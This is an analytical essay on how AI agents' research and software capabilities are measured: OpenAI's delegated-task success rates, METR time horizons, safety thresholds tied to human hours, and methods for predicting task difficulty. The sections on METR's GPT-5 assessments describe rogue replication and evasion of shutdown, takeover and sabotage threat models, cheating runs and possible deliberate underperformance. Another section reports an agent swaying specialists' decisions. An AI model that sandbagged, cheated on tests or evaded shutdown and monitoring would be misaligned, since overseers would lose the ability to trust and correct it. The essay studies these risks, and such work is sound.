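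OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. If the classifier found 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample of the work. A passing test leaves a clear record, but it can take months to learn whether advice on which experiment to run next was good, so success rates calculated this way mostly describe the research work that is easiest to check.

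Agents often needed help to succeed on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

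Unaided success also depends on how researchers behave. A researcher running four agents at once, as a growing number at OpenAI do, has less time to interrupt any of them. Some tasks that would have succeeded with help then succeed without it, and others fail because nobody corrected the agent.

### Success by human time

OpenAI's second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on November 18 and uses an updated method. The first two rows of the table show the unaided success rates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are rough estimates from a success curve drawn through those two rates, with each rate plotted at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

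| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope (fall in log-odds per doubling of human time) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The slopes are on either side of 0.6, the average slope on METR's tasks. Over this narrow range, longer research tasks were harder for OpenAI's agents by about as much as METR's results suggest.

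The horizons are much shorter than METR's, which had reached about a work week for the best models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam uses scores on a general capability index to estimate that METR's horizons for comparable models would be 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

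Part of this gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure different people's time. METR timed people who were new to the code, and on METR's own code such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. This difference could explain most of the gap even if the delegated tasks were no harder for models than METR's. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify, but people disagree about what this means, according to Newsroom America.

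Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. In the rough curves, too, the 80% horizon rose by only three minutes while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve shallower. But an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated from tasks at least seven times as long, so it is weak evidence of slow progress.

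### Monitoring training runs and writing serving code

Agents' success varied more with the kind of work than between the two ranges of human time. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users.

The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring tasks as for serving tasks. Given the slopes in the table, human time could explain this whole difference only if serving tasks took people 11 to 39 times as long. If a typical check of a training run takes a person 15 minutes, a typical piece of serving code would have to take about 3 to 10 hours.

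Those times are plausible, since monitoring can mean a quick look at some graphs, so human time may explain a good part of the spread. But if both kinds of task usually take a few hours, human time explains very little of it. October's success rate was 11 percentage points lower in the longer time range than in the shorter one, while the gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points. Comparing monitoring with serving code within a single time range would show which explanation is right.

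The two success rates may also measure different things. If 75 of every 100 training runs have no problems, an agent that always reports no problems would be right 75% of the time but miss every faulty run. An agent writing serving code has no such default answer, because the code has to work and run fast enough. Before relying on an agent to monitor training, a researcher would want to know how often it catches the runs that go wrong.

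### What researchers choose to hand over

Within the two ranges of human time, the log-odds of success rose by 1.0 and 1.3 in seven months, or about 1.8 and 2.2 a year. With a slope of 0.6, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies a rise of about 2.0 a year. So delegated research tasks seem to have become easier for agents about as fast as METR's tasks did, if researchers kept delegating the same kinds of tasks.

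EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that its staff might be delegating different work than before, so the higher rates can't be attributed to better agents alone. Like the people who bring tasks to Claude, researchers tend to delegate tasks they expect agents to do well, and their expectations change with experience.

Suppose an agent succeeds unaided on 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the tasks that researchers give it are routine, its overall success rate is 23%. Once the researchers learn what the agent does well, they might raise the routine share to 72%. Its success rate would then be 46%, even though the agent hadn't improved. OpenAI's figures for March and October are also 23% and 46%.

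The overall success rate can also fall while the agent gets better. Suppose the agent improves to 75% on routine tasks and 25% on unusual ones, and the researchers come to trust it enough that only 20% of the tasks they delegate are routine. The overall success rate then drops from 46% to 35%.

In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which suggests that they had become more ambitious. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes the same shift among users of Codex, its coding agent. In May 2026, more than 70% of users asked Codex to do a task that would take a person over an hour. If the tasks in each range of human completion time also became more demanding, the doubling since March understates the agents' progress.

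The direction isn't certain, because researchers may also have learned to write clearer instructions and to avoid tasks that had failed before. Even so, selection alone could explain the doubling in the invented example only if the share of routine tasks nearly tripled, whereas OpenAI describes a move towards harder work. Most of the improvement is probably real, then, though some of it may come from better tools and instructions.

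Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the task in advance. METR did this in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (one that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

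Nobody in the pilot could choose a task that suited their model, so a changing mix of tasks can't explain the speed-up. But the pilot covered only one task, and a program can easily measure how fast a script runs. The same two models might differ much less when helping someone decide which experiment is worth running.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks relevant to automating AI research.

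In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers, who build evaluations for a living, scored the designs against what they would accept for their own work. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nonetheless reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

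The two results are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being worth using. For instance, a proposed test could be coherent and well specified but measure something that existing tests already cover. A program could check that the test runs and produces a score, but it couldn't easily check whether anyone would learn from the result.

In the second task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a person needs would probably have been a poor guide to how hard the task was for models. A skilled reader can score a short argument in minutes, while recent models complete programming tasks that take a person about a week.

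Experts often disagree when they rate such work, but comparing models with people helps, because the disagreement lowers the measured performance of both.

A person who has worked with an agent may also be a poor judge of it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) analyse data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. Each specialist made four analytical decisions, and for each one a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

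The specialists followed the agent on 86% of these decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were defensible, so these choices weren't mistakes. But the agent's preference was random, so the specialists' agreement was not evidence that the agent had good judgement.

When a success rate is based on delegated work, a classifier reading the session may count a success because the researcher accepted the agent's analysis and moved on, even if the researcher would have reached a different conclusion alone. METR's staff scored the evaluation designs after models had produced them, so the models had less opportunity to influence the scores.

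### Why training may widen the gap

Much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Choosing a new research direction is harder to train this way because success is not clearly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Training can therefore make automatically scored tasks much easier for a model while barely changing how hard it finds other tasks.

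People's ranking of the tasks stays the same, so the human and model rankings become less similar. The table shows an invented model before and after training on automatically scored tasks.

| Task | Human time | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score an argument | 30 minutes | 65% | 70% |
| Fix a bug | 1 hour | 55% | 95% |
| Plan an experiment | 4 hours | 35% | 40% |
| Speed up a program | 8 hours | 25% | 85% |

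Before training, the model succeeds less often the longer a task takes people, so the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model is 1. After training, fixing the bug is the easiest task for the model and speeding up the program is the second easiest. The correlation is now zero, although the model has improved at every task.

The resources each attempt needs probably have a similar effect. A model can practise a short coding puzzle thousands of times with little computing, but a thousand attempts at a task that requires training another model for a day take a thousand days of computing. Models therefore get less practice at such tasks and at using a limited budget well. Agents did unexpectedly badly on METR's hidden-function tasks, where each test was costly.

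Two observations fit this account. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the fast recent growth in horizons could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, because the tasks measure coding, which AI companies focus on disproportionately. The log-odds of success also rose about four times as fast on METR's tasks as on the office tasks in MIT's survey, although noisy ratings could have produced much of that difference.

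Other evidence counts against it. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the analysis. METR scored all of its original tasks automatically, so they were poorly suited to comparing tasks with and without automatic scoring.

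A direct test would take two copies of the same model and train only one further on automatically scored tasks. If the trained copy improved at coding but not at designing evaluations, the extra training would be the likely cause of the gap. Comparing coding with philosophy in a finished model can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the two subjects.

### Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over

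Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

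METR's results are good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Models also improved at designing evaluations over the past year, and there is no obvious way to compare a move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with several doublings of a time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

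There are also reasons to expect gains on checkable tasks to help with research as a whole. Many research questions have measurable answers, such as whether a change to the training method makes a model better at predicting text. Running many experiments can also make up for weak judgement. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas work, but only one in twenty of an agent's do. The agent will find as many good ideas as the researcher if it can test four times as many ideas.

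This argument is weakest where experiments need a lot of computing power. OpenAI names computing power as one limit on progress, and says this limit may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If testing an idea uses thousands of chips for weeks, a company can't test four times as many ideas, so it still needs someone who can tell which ones are promising.

So far, OpenAI's agents do little of that work. In its September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development" in November. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If judgement took a fifth of their time and agents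 did everything else instantly, research could go at most five times as fast.

Together, the two reports support the conclusion that agents can take over a growing share of well-defined research tasks and speed up research considerably without much judgement of their own. The important evidence for automation of the whole process would be an agent whose choices of experiments turned out as well as those of good researchers. A success rate on delegated coding tasks doesn't measure the quality of those choices.

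Outsiders can do little to check how much AI already speeds up research. According to Newsroom America, a METR study from early November claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, agents could produce that speedup while people still made every decision about what to study.

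## Safety thresholds stated in human hours

AI companies also use the time tasks take people to decide how much protection a model needs. Waiting for proof that a model can automate AI research, or keep itself running after an escape, may mean acting too late, so companies look for an easier test that a model would pass earlier. In 2025, Anthropic and METR both used software tasks that take people hours as such a test. The test can mislead if the tasks that lead to harm are much easier or harder for models than software tasks that take people the same time.

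### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It sets two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches the lower one if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic must then be able to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model, and must explain how it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can dramatically speed up AI progress, and Anthropic must then protect it against attacks by governments.

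Neither ability is easy to test, so Anthropic set an earlier checkpoint, which a model reached if it could complete "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own. Until a model could do this, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. Once a model could, Anthropic would aim to have the security for the lower threshold nearly in place, publish an update and start testing for the thresholds themselves. A model that reached the checkpoint wasn't necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer use failure on software tasks to show that it was safe.

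The checkpoint doesn't specify a success rate, and its range of two to eight hours is wide. At METR's average slope, a model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks succeeds on only 23% of eight-hour ones. But the best models soon passed the whole range. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours by March 2026.

### METR's argument about GPT-5

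METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release to find out whether the model, or models soon after it, could cause a catastrophe. METR looked for two abilities that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model obtains money and computers, runs independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down.

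METR concluded that GPT-5 and further incremental development were unlikely to pose these risks. It defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this definition was close to circular, because it described future models by how capable they would turn out to be. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI might build in the next six months.

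GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates, and allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give horizons below 20 hours.

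A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert longer, such as METR's example of recreating a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR considered this horizon too short for either dangerous ability, and concluded that the takeover risk from OpenAI's models over those six months was very low unless progress suddenly accelerated.

In general form, the argument is:

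1. Causing the harm requires tasks that take people at least H hours.
2. The model usually fails H-hour tasks in the test suite.
3. Therefore the model is unlikely to cause the harm.

The conclusion follows only if the H-hour tasks needed to cause harm are at least as hard for the model as the H-hour tasks in the suite.

### Harm without long tasks

METR argues that only very capable agents could speed up research tenfold, mainly because of the reliability this would require. Researchers would have a tenth of the time they used to spend. METR expects that reviewing and correcting an agent's code would often take longer than that, so agents would have to work with almost no oversight. The GDPval figures for office work support this, because professionals' review time would keep the speed-up below fourfold even if every attempt were good enough. Task length matters to this argument because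 agents are less reliable on long tasks.

Other harms may not require any long task. A programmer who knows a system can disable a safety check in a minute by changing one line, and no limit in human hours can rule out an action that short. METR assessed sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5, but left most of it out of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation because it had trouble deciding which kinds to cover. It acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to a takeover even if the model had neither of the two abilities it had tested for.

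A long plan may also consist of short tasks, such as renting a server and copying files to it, which each take a person minutes. METR thinks rogue replication would still require much more reliability than agents had, because police and fraud investigators would be working against the model. That is plausible, but software tasks without opponents can't show how much reliability would be enough.

### Whether the model really fails

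METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do, so errors that made a model look too weak mattered most. It checked how much two such errors changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon.

| Change to the results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Remove seven tasks that seemed faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count runs that cheated as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
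| Make both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

With both changes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. But the top of the interval is only 2.6 hours below 20, which leaves little room for six months of growth, even though counting cheating as success is deliberately generous to the model.

A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI system to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this, and using a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. METR found no such signs in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, without verifying it, that training had not suppressed the relevant abilities.

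The suite also had a ceiling, and could hardly have confirmed a 20-hour horizon. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and both figures are too high because using the best result on each task favors lucky runs. METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two separate projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours. It failed all five attempts at each, including those by an early version. Two projects are too few to say much about others of that length.

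Even a model that usually fails may succeed often enough to matter. At METR's average slope, a model with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would succeed on 41% of 20-hour tasks. That is too unreliable for an employer to leave it running a research programme unsupervised. But if one success is enough to cause harm and failures go unnoticed, five independent attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so the chance would be lower for many tasks, but the model would then succeed almost every time on others.

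### When people and models find different steps hard

The argument gives false reassurance when a harmful task is long for people but easy for models. Suppose a plan depends on finding one inconsistency in 10,000 pages of technical manuals. A specialist might need several weeks to read them, while a model could search them in an hour. Someone relying on a three-hour software horizon might conclude that the model couldn't find the inconsistency. Similarly, OpenAI's model typically spent about three hours of computing on mathematics problems that people had left open for years.

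METR's 20-hour limit was 7.4 times the measured software horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model would therefore have exceeded the limit in any field where its horizon was more than 7.4 times as long as in software. Gaps between fields can be much larger, since METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

That gap is in the safe direction, however, and there are reasons to expect that most others are too. AI companies train their models heavily on programming. METR notes that agents that could complete hour-long coding tasks still made "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine". In its randomised trial with early-2025 tools, which the progress report summarises, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI. METR was therefore right to treat software horizons as a generous estimate, on average,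 of what agents could do elsewhere, but they could still underestimate what agents can do on a particular dangerous task.

False alarms arise when a harmful plan contains a step that is easy for people but hard for models. Suppose a plan has nine long software steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a two-minute phone call with a 5% chance. The whole plan then has a 3% chance of success, even though the model does very well on the long tasks that a threshold would measure.

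If a person makes the phone call, the chance rises to 63%. Such a weakness therefore offers little protection against criminals who use a model, because they can do the steps that people find easy themselves. It protects better against a model acting alone, which would have to hire or deceive someone. The weakness may also disappear quickly, as agents' trouble with OSWorld's two-minute computer tasks mostly did.

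### Hacking contests timed by the fastest team

Organisers of cybersecurity contests record how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. Cybench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2024, uses these times to rank 40 challenges, which took from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Without hints, the models available then solved only challenges that the first team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

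Solving time was therefore a good predictor of where those models would stop succeeding. But a challenge that took the fastest of many teams 11 minutes might take a typical professional an hour or more, so these times aren't comparable with METR's. A late first solution can also mean that teams tried other challenges first. Models have since solved most of the 40 challenges, and the sharp cutoff among 2024 models doesn't show that solving time predicts success as well for newer ones.

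### What a safety margin can cover

A threshold doesn't have to be exact if it is low enough. Anthropic's checkpoint was well below the work of a junior researcher. If software tasks turned out to be somewhat easier for models than research tasks, Anthropic would only have tested more and improved its security earlier than necessary. METR's margin of 7.4 could also allow for considerable error in human times and moderate differences between fields.

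Progress uses up a 7.4-fold margin, or 2.9 doublings, in about 20 months at the original doubling time of seven months and in about 10 months at the latest estimate of 3.6 months. METR's near-worst-case projection for OpenAI in April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and by March its central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't contradict it, but it shows how little time even a cautious projection can leave. If improving security takes a year, a threshold that models will pass in ten months is too high.

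A margin is also useless if the harm doesn't require long tasks, or if the suite has no tasks hard enough to show where the model fails. The second problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

### From hours to broader judgements

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". The model sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic also gave METR some evidence that progress was roughly on trend. METR stated its conclusion in terms of weeks of work, but based it on judgements about how the model failed rather than on a measured horizon.

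By September, METR relied mostly on the developer's own information. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including open-ended research with a written report and a contest to train a small language model quickly. This evidence covers more kinds of work than software tasks do, but outsiders have to trust the company for much of it.

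Anthropic has also changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, which outsiders review. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The report makes eight main claims to argue that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The first is that the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities". The argument therefore still rests partly on limited capability, alongside evidence about the models' goals and Anthropic's safeguards.

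In October, METR's reviewers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

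An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited has to be made again for each new model, and it gets weaker as models improve. If safeguards were the main reason for low risk, a more capable model might still be safe. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and describe the review as relatively lightweight, so a closer look might have raised or lowered their trust in the safeguards.

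METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model can cross that threshold while the risk is still low, because an early warning has to come before the danger to be useful.

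### How far forecasts depend on extrapolation

Companies and governments also want to know when AI models will reach a dangerous level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons in its model of when AI will first be able to automate coding. In the January note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing a single parameter can move this date from 2028 to 2050.

The parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. To see why it matters so much, suppose the horizon is 40 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and automated coding requires eight doublings, to 10,240 hours, or about five years of work.

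| Time each doubling takes compared with the last | Time to reach 10,240 hours |
|---|---|
| 20% less | 17 months |
| 10% less | 23 months |
| The same | 32 months |
| 10% more | 46 months |
| 20% more | 66 months |

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months. An AI that could do anything people can do, however long it takes them, would have no finite horizon, so growth may well speed up at some point. But past data are a poor guide to when that would happen, because the assumptions in the table differ little at first. The second doubling would take four months with steady growth, and between 3.2 and 4.8 months under the other four assumptions. The noise in METR's measurements can easily hide differences this small.

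A member of the AI Futures Project replied to Kwa that steady exponential growth, combined with the member's other settings, would give a date of 2035, but advised against putting much weight on that result. The forecast also depends on how long a horizon automated coding requires, which people dispute. In the example with steady four-month doublings, requiring a horizon 16 times as long would add 16 months.

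## Predicting which tasks models will find hard

Forecasts and safety thresholds stated in hours use the time a task takes people as a stand-in for how hard it is for models. Several research groups have tried to improve on this. Some estimate a task's difficulty for models from test results and convert it to hours, some predict it before any model attempts the task, and others rate each task on many scales instead of one. All of these methods rely on results from existing models, so they may work less well for new models with different strengths.

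### Converting model results into hours

Timing people is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have no human times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate the missing times from AI models' successes and failures. They collected results on METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, Cybench and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Their table has results for 51% of the combinations of model and task. They then fit an extended version of the Rasch formula:

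log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A task's discrimination describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It is about 3.9 for METR's tasks and 1.1 for GDPval's. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty therefore succeeds 98% of the time on a typical METR task and 75% on a typical GDPval task.

Liu and colleagues convert difficulty into hours by fitting a straight line to the difficulty of METR's tasks and the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line has an R² of 0.81. They use the same line to predict how long humans would take on every task in the other benchmarks.

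On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rise from each of the developers' time bands to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions are within a factor of two of the time the fastest human team took, but R² is only 0.45. This could happen if most challenges took similar times, because even a rough guess would then often be within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model solved, which probably removed many of the longest.

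The close match on Cybench is also slightly suspicious. METR timed individual professionals, so an accurate prediction on its scale should be well above the fastest team's time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated much longer times from the task descriptions. Liu and colleagues count these as overestimates, but the estimates may be closer to what a typical professional would need.

BRIDGE assumes that the relationship between human time and model difficulty on METR's tasks holds for all tasks. But METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, so a two-minute computer task could be as hard for a model as a software task of 80 to 200 minutes. BRIDGE would then estimate that the computer task takes people 80 to 200 minutes, because it has no data on how quickly they do it.

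GDPval seems to have the opposite problem. The predicted times are most often between 4 and 15 minutes, while the professionals who wrote the tasks estimated a median of five hours. Lenient scoring may explain part of the gap, since Gemini 3 Pro judged the work without seeing the professional's version, and work with minor mistakes could still count as a success. Even so, an error of 20 times or more suggests that BRIDGE's hours measure how hard a task is for models. They describe how long a person would take on a METR task that models find about equally hard.

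Krsteski and Meyer tested the link between human and model difficulty on 1,676 tasks with human times, from a wider mix of benchmarks. The rank correlation between actual human times and those predicted from model difficulty was only 0.42. It was similar, at 0.46, on benchmarks they had left out of the fit, though it varied a lot between benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The two estimates are only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times and many of METR's results for older models. Newer models such as GPT-5 had no results on METR's tasks in the table, so their horizons depend on the other benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects which model ranks higher. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's capability index,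 which uses a similar method, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first.

### Predicting difficulty before any run

BRIDGE needs models to attempt tasks first, so it can't help someone still deciding which tasks to include in a benchmark. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the request, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution to predict the difficulty of coding tasks that no agent has attempted.

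Claude Opus 4.6 rates each task on questions such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check the result. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates it too. Another model converts the request and solution into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents their content. A regression then relates the ratings and the embedding to the difficulty of tasks that agents have already attempted.

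The request alone leaves out much of what makes a task hard. On SWE-bench Verified, information about the tests improved predictions of difficulty more than information about the existing code did. This fits OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's tasks are hard because of what their hidden tests check. On GSO, where agents must make programs faster, the reference solution helped most.

Ge and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares their predictor with a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate, and with an upper limit calculated using difficulties estimated from the actual results.

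| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The scores in the first column are well above 0.5, even though a predictor that knows only the agents' averages treats every task as equally hard. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a weak one on 20%, and both attempt the same number. Then 80% of the successes come from the strong agent and 80% of the failures come from the weak one. If we pair a random success with a random failure, the predictor ranks the success higher in 64% of pairs and lower in 4%. The other 32% are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.80.

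Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in their own data. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, although such a predictor can't rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

Ge and colleagues report the simple baseline, so their results are still informative, but the improvement over it matters more than the score itself. Their predictor closes 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit on SWE-bench Verified, and 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, the best AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.57) and 0.74 on GSO (baseline 0.64).

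Krsteski and Meyer avoid the problem with AUC by comparing the predicted and observed rankings of tasks within each benchmark. Their 17 benchmarks also cover mathematics, web navigation and office work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about a task. Small open models then process this text, and the researchers record how uncertain these models are about each next token. The full predictor combines these measurements with an embedding and simple facts about the task and its benchmark.

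The rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it included none. Predictions based only on the length of the task description had a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases. Given two tasks from the same benchmark, another version of the predictor correctly identified the harder one 68% of the time, or 60% of the time when the benchmark was not in its training data, compared with 50% by chance.

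These predictions use about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times. They are accurate enough to help narrow a large pool of candidate tasks, but not to establish that any particular task is hard. They are least accurate for a new benchmark, whose designers have no earlier results to learn from.

### Finding broken and memorised tasks

Once agents have attempted the tasks, prediction errors can help identify possible problems with them. Krsteski and Meyer subtract each task's predicted difficulty from its observed difficulty, measuring both in standard deviations within the benchmark. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken or impossible, and one that is much easier may have been in the models' training data.

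Two SWE-bench Verified tickets from OpenAI's audit illustrate this. The predictor gave both a difficulty of 0.05. OpenAI had found that one leaves out information that the tests require. Agents solved it in 9% of attempts, and its observed difficulty was 1.46, which is 1.41 above the prediction. OpenAI had cited the other as an example of contamination. Agents solved it in 72% of attempts, and its observed difficulty was 0.56 below the prediction.

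Both gaps are in the expected direction, but two chosen examples can't show how often the method works. A correlation of 0.40 means that the predictor accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in difficulty, so large gaps should be common even among sound tasks. If the errors follow a bell curve, a benchmark of 500 tickets would have about 135 that are at least 0.56 easier than predicted and about 30 that are at least 1.41 harder. A large gap is therefore a reason to inspect a task, but not enough to discard it.

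The two faults can also hide each other. A ticket with both a faulty test and a memorised solution, like the one GPT-5.2 solved by recalling a missing parameter, might look normal.

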